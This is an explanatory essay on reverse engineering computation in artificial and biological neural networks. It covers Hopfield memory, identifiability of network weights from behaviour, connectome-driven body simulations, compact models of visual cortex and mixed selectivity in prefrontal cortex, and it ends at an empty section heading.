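# Reverse engineering how computation emerges in artificial and biological neural networks

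## What problem do brains and artificial networks share?

A brain is a network of neurons, cells that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. An artificial neural network is a computer program that does arithmetic on many simple units and the adjustable numbers, called weights, that connect them. Nobody designed either one part by part. Evolution, growth and experience shaped the brain, and an automatic procedure called training set the weights. Researchers therefore have to use observation and experiment to find out how such a network recognises a face or finishes a sentence. This is reverse engineering, which means establishing what a system computes and how its parts do it. In AI it is called mechanistic interpretability, which *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms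 that people can understand.

### From one unit to a network

The same rough description fits a neuron and an artificial unit, and the word "unit" will do for both. A unit takes in numbers x₁, x₂, … xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed function:

y = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here y is the unit's output, or activation. The weight wⱼ is positive if input j excites the unit and negative if it inhibits it. The bias b is a constant that sets how easily the unit becomes active. The function φ is called the nonlinearity because its graph is not a straight line. A common choice outputs zero for any negative total and leaves positive totals unchanged. When the unit models a neuron, x and y are firing rates (the number of electrical pulses, or spikes, a neuron emits per second) and the weights are synaptic strengths.

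A layer is a set of units that read the same inputs:

y = φ(Wx + b)

Now x, y and b are lists of numbers, and W is a table whose entry Wᵢⱼ is the weight from input j to unit i. A deep network feeds each layer's output to the next. Without φ, a deep network would be equivalent to a single layer, because W₂(W₁x) equals (W₂W₁)x. Today's language models alternate such layers with attention, an operation that lets the activity at one word depend on the activity at earlier words.

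In a recurrent network the units feed back on one another, so activity has a history:

r(t+1) = φ(W r(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here r(t) lists the activity of all units at time step t, W contains the weights between units, and U contains the weights from the outside input x(t). Models of brain circuits often use a continuous-time version, τ dh/dt = −h + Wφ(h) + Ux + b, where h lists the units' total inputs, φ(h) lists their firing rates, and τ sets how quickly they respond.

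### Why the weights are not an explanation

Engineers train a network by choosing a goal and a rule that adjusts the weights towards it, then running the rule. The Technion's *Reverse engineering trained networks* likens their position to knowing roughly how evolution works without understanding the biology of a particular organism. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard to Understand* (2025), Martin Wattenberg, who studies language models at Harvard, made the same point by saying that a gardener can water a tomato plant and weed around it with no idea how the plant works.

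Training produces a file of numbers. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) point out in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* that AlexNet, the image classifier that made deep networks famous in 2012, has eight layers and 60 million parameters (weights and biases). Current language models have thousands of times as many parameters. With those numbers, anyone can use the equations above to compute the network's output for any input, one input at a time. But this does not give a description shorter than the calculation itself that identifies which properties of a picture mattered or predicts how the network will respond to pictures nobody has tried.

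Brains and artificial networks are hard to understand partly because they are large, but also because many units can together perform a computation that none of them performs alone. This can happen even in a network of 30 units. The physicist John Hopfield wondered whether useful computation could arise among simple neurons the way magnetism arises among atoms. In *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, Hopfield (1982) built a memory that recovers a whole item from a part that contains errors, much as a librarian might find a physics article from a year and one author's misspelt name.

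Each unit i in Hopfield's network has a state Vᵢ, either 1 (firing) or 0 (silent). At random moments, one at a time, the units update: Vᵢ becomes 1 if the sum of TᵢⱼVⱼ over the other units exceeds a threshold, and 0 if the sum falls below it. This is the recurrent equation with a step for φ and with T in place of W. To store n patterns, Hopfield set

Tᵢⱼ = Σₛ (2Vᵢˢ − 1)(2Vⱼˢ − 1)

where s runs over the patterns and Vᵢˢ is the state of unit i in pattern s. Each product is +1 if units i and j agree in that pattern and −1 if they differ, so the weight is just the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements.

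The network can recall a stored pattern because that pattern's own share of the weights pushes each unit towards its correct state. When a network of N units is in the pattern, this push has a strength of about N/2, while the other n − 1 patterns add random interference of about √((n−1)N/2). With 100 units and 10 patterns, the push is 50 and the interference about 21, so any one unit goes wrong less than 1% of the time. If the weights are symmetric and the thresholds zero, no update can raise the energy E = −½ Σ TᵢⱼVᵢVⱼ, because a unit switches on only when its input sum is positive and off only when it is negative. The network therefore settles into a fixed point, a pattern that no longer changes. In simulations with 30 units and 5 stored patterns, Hopfield flipped up to five units of a stored pattern and the network still reached the nearest memory more than 90% of the time.

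No single unit or weight in this network holds a memory. For example, if a weight in the five-pattern network equals 3, its two units agree in four patterns and differ in one, but you can't tell from the weight which one. The memory also survives crude damage to the weights. If every weight is replaced by its sign, the network can still hold about 64% as many patterns. But recall becomes poor at about 0.15N patterns, and if more are added without any mechanism for forgetting, all of them become irretrievable.

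Hopfield knew which patterns his network stored because he had set its weights, T, himself. Someone given only T could not tell whether he had stored a pattern or its negative, because swapping all the 1s and 0s in a pattern leaves every product in the formula unchanged. Running the network does not settle the question either. From random starting points, about 85% of runs ended in one of ten patterns (the five memories and their negatives), and 10% ended in stable patterns with no obvious meaning. Even in a network this simple, the stored set is not identifiable, in the statistical sense that the evidence does not determine it uniquely.

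### Three levels of description

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels of describing an information-processing system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a supermarket cash register.

The computational level concerns the problem the system solves. A cash register adds prices, so given 89 and 12, it should show 101. The algorithmic level concerns how the system represents the numbers and what steps it takes. The register might store them as decimal digits, add 9 and 2, write 1, carry 1 and move to the next column, or it might store them as 1011001 and 1100 and add them in binary. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as toothed wheels or transistors.

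The levels constrain one another only loosely. Wheels and transistors can run the same decimal procedure, and different procedures can give the same answer. Hopfield's network can also be described at all three levels. The problem it solves is restoring a whole from a part, its algorithm is descent to a nearby energy minimum, and its implementation is a set of on-off units, which could be cells or, as Hopfield suggested, integrated circuits. Much confusion in both fields comes from using evidence at one level to support a claim at another. "This model completes sentences grammatically" is a claim about the problem solved. "It finds the subject, determines whether it is singular, and picks the verb to match" is about the algorithm, and a list of the neurons that encode singular and plural is about implementation. Zhonghao He and colleagues found that interpretability research had mostly focused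 on implementation and neglected the computational level. Researchers disagree about how much of this an account needs before it counts as understanding.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose again that we have the cash register, but its maker is gone and there is no manual. Keying in sums and reading the totals gives evidence from input-output behaviour, which can establish that the machine adds but not whether it works in decimal or binary. Opening the case and watching the parts during a sum corresponds to recording neurons. A lever that moves whenever the total passes 100 may do the carrying, or it may only ring a bell. Tracing which part drives which gives the pattern of connections, which shows what could affect what. Jamming a part to see what goes wrong is perturbation, but jamming the drive shaft also ruins the totals, even though the shaft does no adding.

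The register is an easy case because its maker gave each part one job. According to the Technion's *Comparing experimental neural activity to trained neural networks*, parts of the brain "misbehave". For example, a neuron in the prefrontal cortex that becomes active when one object is remembered may not become active when the same object is remembered in a different context.

Experimenters can record only a small fraction of a brain's neurons, a good deal less than the headline figures suggest. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, pooled recordings from 699 probes in 139 mice that all performed the same task. They detected 621,733 sources of spikes, many of which combined several neurons. Only 75,708 passed as well-isolated single neurons, about 108 per probe, while a mouse brain has tens of millions of neurons. Optical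 imaging records more neurons at once but with less precise timing. *Scale-free behavioral dynamics directly linked with scale-free cortical dynamics* draws on simultaneous recordings of more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex, sampled three times a second, although a spike lasts about a millisecond. Probes keep improving. Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*, used two new ones to record from more than 20 regions of the mouse brain through 3,072 channels.

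The fruit fly is the leading example of mapped neural wiring. In June 2026, a team led from Harvard and Princeton published a connectome, a map of neurons and the synapses between them, for a fly's whole central nervous system, which has about 160,000 neurons (SciTechDaily, *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly*). A male fly's connectome, with 166,700 neurons, followed in September (WebWire, *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*).

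In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), Chris Olah, who helped found mechanistic interpretability, listed differences between brains and artificial networks. Most of the right-hand column below comes from that list and from Barrett and colleagues.

| What an experimenter can get | In a brain | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Share of units recorded | A small fraction at once in mammals | All of them, for as many inputs as one likes |
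| Connections | Complete maps for a few small animals; strengths mostly unmeasured | Every connection, with its exact weight |
| Perturbation | Light can silence or drive chosen neurons for a while; no two trials start from the same state | Any unit or weight set to any value, undone, and repeated exactly |
| Noise | Recording noise, tiring synapses, neurons that change over days | No recording noise; the same units are there unchanged the next day |
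| Learning process | Rule uncertain; most of the animal's experience unrecorded | Rule and training data on record; copies from any stage of training |

Repeatability may be an underrated advantage of artificial networks. Neuroscientists in different laboratories can never study the same neuron, but everyone who works on the image classifier InceptionV1 can look up unit 4c:447 and find that it detects cars. This access requires the model's weights, which the companies with the strongest models mostly keep private, so outsiders can study only how those models behave.

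Yet the full access to artificial networks shown in the right-hand column has not led to an understanding of them. Barrett and colleagues argued in 2018 that if full access to a simpler system leaves it unexplained, better instruments for studying the brain will be necessary but not sufficient. Their premise has held up, as the November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still concludes that nobody understands how these networks work.

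### Two traditions, similar steps

Neuroscientists first studied single cells, partly because their electrodes could record little else. In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at a particular place, and others later found cells that respond to faces. In the 1980s some researchers began to study the information that many cells carry jointly, and later how that joint activity changes over time. *Computation Through Neural Population Dynamics*, a 2020 review by Vyas, Golub and colleagues, covers this later work. One way to study these dynamics is to train an artificial recurrent network on an animal's task and then analyze how the trained network performs it. David Sussillo, a pioneer of this method, has held posts at Stanford, Google Brain and Meta, according to The Transmitter's profile *David Sussillo*.

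Interpretability researchers also started by studying single units in image classifiers, where they found detectors for curves and dog heads. They then traced circuits, which are sets of connected units or features that carry out a step of the computation, and moved on to language models. Much of this work appeared on blogs and forums. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka recount that when it reached academic conferences, specialists in language processing complained that the newcomers were rediscovering old methods.

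Researchers study brains and artificial networks with some of the same methods. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) observes that the linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a variable off a network's activations, is essentially the multi-voxel pattern analysis long used in brain imaging. Ideas have also moved from artificial networks to neuroscience, or at least developed in parallel. In *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ba (2025) describes using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activity into a few components at a time, to separate the value of a stimulus from its salience in the responses of dopamine neurons. Sparse autoencoders have since become a standard tool for studying language models.

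Barrett and colleagues wrote of a "shared challenge", and He and colleagues called it a "joint grand challenge". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) locates the common problem in the reasoning from evidence to mechanism. In human vision, for example, researchers can decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of those areas predict how people categorise it. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task does not require. In both cases, finding the information does not show that the system uses it. Neuroscience's standard methods also failed on a microprocessor in 2017, even though a chip is not biological and its workings are known, which suggests that the problem lies in the reasoning rather than in the biology.

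### Reasons for doubt

The equations at the start of this comparison describe firing rates, but neurons send spikes. Hopfield defended the simplification by arguing that the information often lies in a short-time average of the firing rate, and noted a rival model in which the relative timing of spikes was central. Hopfield (1984) later showed, in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties*, that units with graded outputs behave collectively much like on-off ones. This weakens the objection that on-off units are too crude, but it doesn't address circuits in which spike timing carries the information.

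Cell types and chemistry raise a deeper difficulty, to my mind the most serious one for method.

An artificial network consists entirely of its weights and activations, but no one has a complete list of the parts a brain uses to compute. Its neurons belong to many types and release different chemicals, some of which change how whole populations respond. Meshulam and colleagues recorded in several regions that supply such chemicals, but did not try to establish which neurons release which. Hessameddin Akhlaghpour proposes, in work that The Transmitter features, that RNA molecules may also compute. If something like this is right, a perfect record of every spike and synapse would still miss part of the brain's computation.

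Brains also control bodies, and a language model that reads and writes text has no counterpart to this. According to SciTechDaily, the fly connectome suggests that local circuits for the body parts involved control many of the fly's actions, without a single command centre in the brain. In the mice recorded for the brain-wide map, activity was correlated with impending movement almost everywhere the probes reached.

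Brains evolved under pressure to save energy, whereas engineers need artificial networks to fit in computer memory. Training these networks relies on backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to an error. Barrett and colleagues count it among the features that make artificial networks biologically implausible. They leave open whether the two kinds of network arrive at similar algorithms. Good predictions would not settle the question, because a model can predict brain data accurately without explaining them, as Serre and Pavlick (2025) warn in *From Prediction to Understanding*.

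These differences are a strong reason not to assume that a mechanism found in an artificial network also exists in an animal's brain. Similar standards of evidence can still apply to both, because a correlation between a unit's activity and a stimulus shows equally little in either system about how the system uses that activity.

At Cosyne 2026, a large computational neuroscience conference, Olah urged the audience to study language models, arguing that people who cannot work out a language model probably cannot work out a brain. In *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), an attendee agreed with the argument but thought it missed the point of the conference, because many of the people who wanted to study intelligent systems in general had already left for AI. Those who stayed wanted to know about animals (the attendee preferred "worm intelligence").

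## How much can be learned from inputs and outputs alone?

Someone who sends prompts to a language model and reads the replies, without access to its weights, sees only its inputs and outputs. A neuroscientist who shows pictures to an animal and records how one cell responds is in much the same position. Engineers call the step from such data to a model "system identification", which Bagherian, Gornet and colleagues (2021) describe in *Fine-Grained System Identification of Nonlinear Neural Circuits* as using statistical methods to build models of systems from measured data.

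The investigator first chooses a family of models f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a list of adjustable numbers, such as weights. The investigator then collects pairs of inputs and outputs (x, y) and adjusts θ to minimise the total squared error, Σ (f(x; θ) − y)². Testing the model on pairs kept out of the fit helps detect whether it has merely memorised its data. A model that passes this test can predict outputs, but reverse engineering also requires the fitted θ to describe the system's actual parts. This follows only if no other θ would have fitted equally well.

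### Different parts, identical behaviour

Usually, some other setting of the parameters θ would produce the same outputs from the same inputs. For example, a network might have one hidden unit (a unit between input and output) that applies relu, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative totals with zero. With an input weight of 3 and an output weight of 2, the network computes 2·relu(3x), which equals the 1·relu(6x) it would compute with weights of 6 and 1. Both give 6x when x is positive and 0 otherwise. In general, a·relu(wx) equals (a/c)·relu(cwx) for any positive c, so no experiment on only the input x and output y can show whether a weak synapse leads into the unit and a strong one out of it, or the reverse.

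Rescaling preserves the wiring diagram, but other changes that leave the outputs the same can alter it. One hidden unit can compute 6·relu(x), but two units can compute the same function as 2·relu(x) + 4·relu(x), or as 10·relu(x) − 4·relu(x), where the second unit inhibits the output. An anatomist would call these three different circuits. Even more circuits are possible if the input also connects directly to the output, because relu(x) = x + relu(−x). A unit that responds to light can then be replaced by one that responds to darkness, if the direct connection is adjusted to compensate.

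That last ambiguity matters in the retina, where some signals skip a layer of cells. Bagherian and colleagues simulated small circuits modelled on the retina, with 36 or 96 working synapses, and tried to recover them from images and output responses alone. Their fitting method, which favours solutions with few connections, failed completely when any weight could be positive or negative. When they specified which weights were excitatory and which inhibitory, it recovered most of the structure and the strengths. This is realistic information to supply, because neuroscientists often know the signs from the type of cell. They also applied the method to recordings from four types of output cell in the mouse retina. For one type, the results matched the accepted circuit and included a possible addition to it. For the other three, they provided hypotheses.

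All these equalities are exact. Networks can also differ more deeply while performing equally well on a task. *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks* (Huang and Rajan, 2026) found such differences across thousands of trained recurrent networks.

### A theorem that points the other way

For one large class of networks, behaviour does determine the weights. Albertini and Sontag (1993), in *For Neural Networks, Function Determines Form*, proved this for recurrent networks such as

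dx/dt = −x + σ(Ax + Bu),  y = Cx

Here x lists the activity of n units, u the inputs and y the outputs. A, B and C hold the weights between units, from inputs to units, and from units to outputs. All units share the nonlinearity σ and start every run at zero. If two such networks give the same output for every possible input signal, then, apart from exceptional cases, they have the same number of units and the same weights, though the units may be listed in a different order. If σ is odd, meaning that σ(−z) = −σ(z), a unit may also have the signs of all its incoming and outgoing weights reversed.

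A single unit with tanh in place of relu shows why. Tanh is an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. The functions 2·tanh(3x) and 1·tanh(6x) both have slope 6 at zero, but the first levels off at 2 and the second at 1, so their outputs differ for large inputs. More generally, if c·tanh(bx) = c′·tanh(b′x) for all x, then equal slopes at zero require cb = c′b′, and equal third derivatives there require cb³ = c′b′³. Dividing the second equation by the first gives b² = b′², which leaves only the sign undetermined. This works because tanh bends at a definite scale, whereas relu has the same shape at every scale.

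Nonlinearity makes the weights identifiable, although it is usually blamed for making networks hard to understand. If σ were linear, infinitely many sets of weights would produce exactly the same behaviour, because we could use any invertible matrix T to replace A, B and C with T⁻¹AT, T⁻¹B and CT. With a suitable nonlinearity, a network of n units has at most 2ⁿ·n! equivalent sets of weights, or 48 for three units, and these differ only in the labelling and signs of the units.

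The theorem is consistent with the examples above because it holds only under certain conditions. The function σ must be smooth, and at zero its value and second derivative must be zero, while its slope and some higher derivative must not be. Relu fails because it has a corner at zero. The proof also assumes that every input reaches every unit and that no two units have the same input weights (or, for odd σ, weights that differ only in sign), which excludes a unit split in two. Finally, the inputs must be able to move the activity in every direction, and activity in every direction must eventually affect the outputs. Weights drawn at random satisfy the conditions on the weights with probability one. But brains are not wired at random, and most of their neurons get no direct input from the eye or ear.

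Albertini and Sontag showed that when σ is very smooth, a single input signal can in principle distinguish all the networks covered by the theorem by their outputs. The signal can be as short as one likes, and almost any random signal will do. They proved a matching result for networks that update in discrete steps in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*.

But the theorem assumes that the output is known exactly. Suppose an experimenter comparing the two tanh units can only use inputs up to 0.05. The units' outputs then differ by at most about 0.007, or roughly 2%, and measurement noise of 5% would hide the difference unless the experimenter averaged many repetitions. If no available input is large enough to reach the curved part of a unit's response, the unit is in practice linear, and a linear network's weights cannot be determined from its behaviour. Albertini and Sontag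 left the effect of noise, the amount of data required and the design of a practical algorithm as open problems. The theorem is even harder to apply to an animal, because its neurons do not all share one σ, its nervous system never starts from rest, and many of its inputs go unrecorded.

Artificial networks are better subjects because researchers can choose any input and the outputs have no noise. The output of a ReLU network consists of flat pieces joined at creases, and each crease marks the inputs at which some unit switches on. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Kording (2019) located the creases by querying the network and used them to work out the weights. They could often recover a deep network, up to symmetries that don't change its output.

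*Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that works for other nonlinearities too. The researchers trained several new networks, each wider than the target, to imitate its outputs. Imitators no wider than the target got stuck in poor solutions, but those four times as wide reliably came close to perfect imitation. An almost perfect imitator has to contain a copy of each of the target's units, along with spare units that duplicate one another or cancel out. The copies recur across imitators and most of the spare units do not, so grouping the units by similarity identifies the target's units. The recovered layers were less than 10% larger than the target's. These networks were small, however, and Martinelli and colleagues knew of no recovery method shown to work at large scale.

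### A worm's brain in a fly's body

Nobody has anything like this control over a brain, and a model of a brain can reproduce an animal's behaviour even when the model's internal workings are plainly wrong. In 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, announced that it had "uploaded" a fruit fly's brain, and released a video of the brain moving a virtual body. By the company's own account, the brain is a simulation based on a fly connectome. It receives signals from a model of the fly's visual motion pathway and drives NeuroMechFly, a published virtual body with 87 joints. According to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, the company joined the pieces with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a network by trial and error to earn a reward.

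Two weeks later, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington posted a reply, *The digital sphinx*. They connected a virtual fly's body to the brain of the nematode *C. elegans*, a legless worm with 302 neurons.

The worm's connectome supplied a recurrent network with fixed weights. A trainable network translated sensory signals from the fly's body into input for the worm's neurons, and the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning adjusted only the trainable network, rewarding it when the virtual legs moved like those of real flies. Through this training, the sphinx learned to walk convincingly.

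Brunton and colleagues concluded that training a model with many adjustable parameters to imitate behaviour reveals little about biology, even if the model contains real biological wiring. They suggested that a randomly connected network could replace the worm's brain, because all the learning happens in the translator. Engineers deliberately do something similar in reservoir computing, where a fixed random network mixes its inputs into many different signals and training adjusts only how the system reads them out. In their view, a useful model needs detailed biological data and must make predictions that experiments can refute.

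Brunton and colleagues had not tried a random network in the sphinx, an obvious gap that reviewers at the journal *eLife* pointed out. One review asked them to replace the worm with a random network, a shuffled connectome or some simpler system. Another noted that the worm also moves by rhythmic undulation, so the translator might have been using a real biological rhythm.

Such a rhythm would make the task much easier. A translator can combine the signals sin t and cos t into 3·sin t + 4·cos t, which equals 5·sin(t + 53°). With other multipliers, it can produce a rhythm of any strength and timing, and so can supply one for each leg. A third reviewer therefore doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless", and suspected that a worm's brain would do worse at a behaviour such as visual navigation.

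The same reviewer asked how Brunton and colleagues would have found out that their model was useless if they had not known it from the start. The walking would have looked just as good if they had put a fly's brain in the middle and connected the senses properly. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, proposed in The Transmitter the missing control that would answer much of this question, which is to put a random network in the same place. If the model walks equally well, the walking is no evidence for the wiring. Philip Shiu, head of engineering at Eon, conceded there that the company's fly was not a "full blown copy" and suggested calling it a digital twin or an embodied model.

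### Opening the model instead of the brain

Cowley's own research makes better use of predictive models. It concerns V4, an area midway along the macaque visual pathway whose neurons respond to colours, textures and curves. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) recorded V4 neurons while monkeys looked at natural images, trained a deep network to predict the responses, and used what they had so far to guide the next round of recording. This closed loop addresses the problem of the two tanh units because it lets the experimenter use scarce recording time on images the model can learn from. The resulting model outperformed its competitors by more than 30%, according to Technology Networks' *Miniaturized AI Model Recreates the Primate Visual System*.

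It also had 60 million parameters, so the team had replaced one network they couldn't understand with another. They then compressed it into models that had comparable accuracy with 5,000 times fewer parameters, or about 12,000. (Technology Networks puts the reduction at about a thousandfold.) These models were small enough to analyse part by part. Their early stages all used similar filters for simple properties such as edges and colours. The models differed in a later step, which Cowley and colleagues call consolidation, where each combined the shared signals in its own way to produce a particular preference.

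Cowley and colleagues studied a model neuron that preferred dots. By tracing how it consolidated the early signals, they found a mechanism for detecting dots, which led them to a hypothesis about the circuit behind real dot-selective neurons in V4. Experimenters can test whether such neurons prefer dots by recording their responses to images. But many circuits could produce the same preference, so to test the proposed circuit, experimenters would have to record or disturb the cells that send input to the neuron.

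The shared filters are weaker evidence about the brain than they seem, because the compact models came from the same large model and may have inherited their similarities from it. The compression itself is stronger evidence, especially since Cowley and colleagues found that models of two other visual areas, V1 and IT, could also be compressed greatly. Predicting a single neuron's response to a still image does not require millions of parameters. Pecchia reports in *Small Models, Big Insights into Vision* that the team is now extending the models to video.

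Reduction can go further when the conditions are narrower. Neuroscientists who model the rat's whisker system started from simulated cortical neurons with thousands of parameters for their shape, ion channels and inputs. They looked at one situation, a passive touch of a whisker in an anaesthetised rat, and searched for the fewest features of the input that would predict whether the neuron fired. They needed just three: where on the cell the active synapses were, how recently they had been active, and whether the neuron itself had just fired. In outline,

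P(spike) = φ( Σ s(dᵢ)·k(τᵢ) − h )

where the sum runs over active synapses, dᵢ is a synapse's distance from the cell body and τᵢ the time since it was active. The functions s and k give the weight for each distance and delay, with separate versions for excitatory and inhibitory synapses, and h is a penalty for recent firing. This formula predicted the simulated neurons' firing with 97% accuracy, and it took much the same form for seven neurons of very different shapes. It tells us what those neurons compute in that situation without telling us how their channels and branches do it. Even the "what" may change, since a rat that actively moves its whiskers needs a formula with additional features.

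Other researchers have aimed for breadth. In visual neuroscience, a digital twin is a large network trained to predict the responses of many recorded neurons to any picture or film. Experimenters can test far more stimuli on the twin than an animal could watch. A twin of mouse visual cortex published in *Nature* in 2025 learned from natural films and then also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns, which are quite unlike those films. This is much stronger evidence for the model than accurate predictions for more films would be. However, the twin is also a large network, and someone would have to study its internals to understand how it works.

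Prediction scores on familiar kinds of stimuli distinguish poorly between models. *Mouse visual cortex as a limited resource system* (2023) compared how well networks of many depths predict responses in mouse visual cortex. Very deep networks did no better than shallow ones, and some with only four convolutional layers (layers that apply the same filters across the whole image) matched or beat networks with far more. The scores alone are not enough to choose between shallow and deep models, but anatomy gives a reason to prefer the shallow ones because it suggests that the mouse's visual system is shallow.

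### What behaviour can rule out

Inputs and outputs are most useful when two candidate algorithms differ in something observable, even if both give the right answers. Suppose the cash register is worn and occasionally loses a carry. A decimal machine adding 89 and 12 shows 91 if it loses the carry from the units column. A binary machine can't show 91 by losing one carry, but it can show 85 if the lost carry is worth 16. An observer can learn more about the mechanism from one such error than from many correct totals, which either machine would produce.

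Timing can distinguish the same two machines when neither makes mistakes. If carries happen one after another and each takes time, a decimal machine is slower on 999 + 1, which sets off three carries, than on 511 + 1, which sets off none. The binary machine is slower on 511 + 1, because 511 in binary is nine ones and adding 1 sets off nine carries, while 999 + 1 sets off only three. The inference depends on the assumption about carries, since a machine that handled them all at once would show no difference. Psychologists face the same difficulty when they use reaction times to argue that people search their memory one item at a time.

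Testing on new inputs is the method that transfers most easily to large networks. A machine that looks up sums in a table ending at 99 + 99 gives the same answers as a machine that adds, until somebody enters 123 + 456. In *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026) applied this kind of test to a simulated larval zebrafish whose circuit they knew completely. The fish watched stripes that moved inward or outward for each eye, which made four arrangements. Lueckmann and colleagues used three arrangements to build models of the fish's 36 neural units and kept the fourth for testing. A language model wrote and revised code for hundreds of candidate models, and an automatic search favoured those with the lowest prediction error.

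The best candidate predicted new data from the three familiar arrangements better than any standard forecasting method, but it failed on the fourth. The influences between its units also did not match those in the real circuit. Both problems arose even though the search used the activity of all 36 units, far more than inputs and outputs alone. When Lueckmann and colleagues also specified which units were connected, but not the strengths or signs of the connections, the search found a model that succeeded on the fourth arrangement and recovered the correct signs and roughly the correct strengths.

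They also found that judging models by prediction error can rule out the correct one. When the true circuit was given past activity but not what the fish was seeing, it predicted less accurately than simply assuming that activity would stay at its recent average. The circuit's activity dies away without visual input, as it should, but the moving stripes had sustained the activity in the simulated fish.

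## What does the activity of neurons reveal?

Even complete recordings of neural activity in the simulated zebrafish were not enough to reveal its circuit. The conclusions a recording can support depend on how it is analyzed. The oldest method is to study each neuron separately, varying one property of the stimulus and plotting the neuron's average response as a tuning curve.

For a cell in visual cortex that responds to tilted bars, the curve is often bell-shaped:

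r(θ) = r₀ + A·exp(−(θ − θ₀)²/2σ²)

Here θ is the bar's orientation, θ₀ is the cell's preferred orientation, r₀ is its background firing rate, A is the height of the bell and σ is its width. Suppose r₀ is 5 spikes per second, A is 45, θ₀ is 90° and σ is 20°. The cell fires at 50 spikes per second for a bar at 90° and at about 32 for a bar at either 70° or 110°, so a rate of 32 fits both orientations. A second cell with the same curve centred on 120° distinguishes them, because it fires at about 7 for the bar at 70° and 45 for the bar at 110°. The orientation therefore has to be read from several cells together, even when every cell follows its curve exactly.

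Researchers have no obvious list of stimuli to vary for an artificial unit, so they look for the inputs that activate it most. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons in artificial neural networks* describes two ways to do this in CLIP, a vision system. One is to run a large set of images through the network and keep those that activate the unit most strongly. The other, feature visualization, computes how each pixel affects the unit and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise its activity. OpenAI found a unit with these methods that responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book character Spider-Man. It resembles the "Halle Berry" neuron neuroscientists had found in the human brain, which responds to photographs and sketches of the actress and to her written name.

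Both tools identify what a unit responds to most strongly but miss its weaker responses. A unit whose top hundred images all show dogs may respond a third as strongly to thousands of other pictures, and the next layer receives those weaker signals too.

### Neurons that respond to combinations

Tuning curves work badly in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain involved in planning and memory, because many cells there respond to odd combinations of things. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti, Stefano Fusi, Earl Miller and colleagues argued that such responses, known as mixed selectivity, are useful to the animal. Their monkeys saw two pictures in sequence and remembered them through a delay. In one task the monkey then had to look at the pictures in the order they had appeared, and in the other it had to judge whether a new sequence matched the first. Four possible pictures gave 12 ordered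 pairs, or 24 conditions across the two tasks.

Rigotti and colleagues altered the data to remove each cell's average preference for a given variable, such as which task the monkey was doing. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the cells' firing rates with a threshold, could still decode that variable from the whole population.

An example with two cells shows how this works. Cell P fires for picture 1 but not picture 2, whatever the task. Cell Q fires for picture 1 in task A and for picture 2 in task B. Averaged over the pictures, each cell fires equally often in both tasks. Yet the rule "task A if both cells fire" gives the right answer for three of the four combinations of picture and task. A linear rule can never get every combination right once the cells' average task preferences are removed, but with 24 combinations and enough varied cells, it could in principle get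 23 right.

The larger claim was about what other neurons can do with such activity. Suppose cell a signals one event and cell b another, each with a 1 or a 0, and a third neuron should fire when exactly one event has occurred (the "exclusive or" of the two). Suppose also that this neuron fires when w₁a + w₂b exceeds a threshold h. For it to fire when either event occurs alone, w₁ and w₂ must each exceed h, and for it to stay silent when neither occurs, h must be at least zero. But then w₁ + w₂ also exceeds h, so any weights that meet these conditions also make the neuron fire when both events occur.

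If we add a cell c that fires only when both events occur, the reading neuron can compute a + b − 2c, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four cases, the right answer each time. The added cell has to mix a and b nonlinearly. A cell that responded to a + b would not help, because the reading neuron could already compute that sum itself.

a and b place the four cases at the corners of a square, and c lifts one corner out of the plane, so the activity has three dimensions instead of two. According to *Distributed processing of color and form in the visual cortex*, the number of classifications a linear readout can make grows exponentially with the dimensionality of the activity. This is why Rigotti and colleagues thought a disorderly-looking population would suit an animal that constantly has to learn new rules.

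Researchers still disagree about how common the useful, nonlinear kind of mixing is. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports only limited nonlinear selectivity in both areas. It is also unclear where the mixing comes from. Cells that receive random inputs mix variables automatically. But when Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014) compared models of such cells with monkey data in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity seen in PFC*, random wiring accounted for only part of the mixing, and learning appears to shape the rest.

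Learning can also reduce dimensionality. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, two macaques learned an exclusive-or rule in which a colour and the shape that followed it jointly predicted a reward. The researchers recorded 376 prefrontal neurons, starting from the first session, and found that dimensionality fell as the monkeys learned. High dimensionality makes thousands of classifications possible, but a monkey following one rule needs only one. High dimensionality therefore looks more like a property of some situations than a fixed feature of the prefrontal cortex.

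### More features than units

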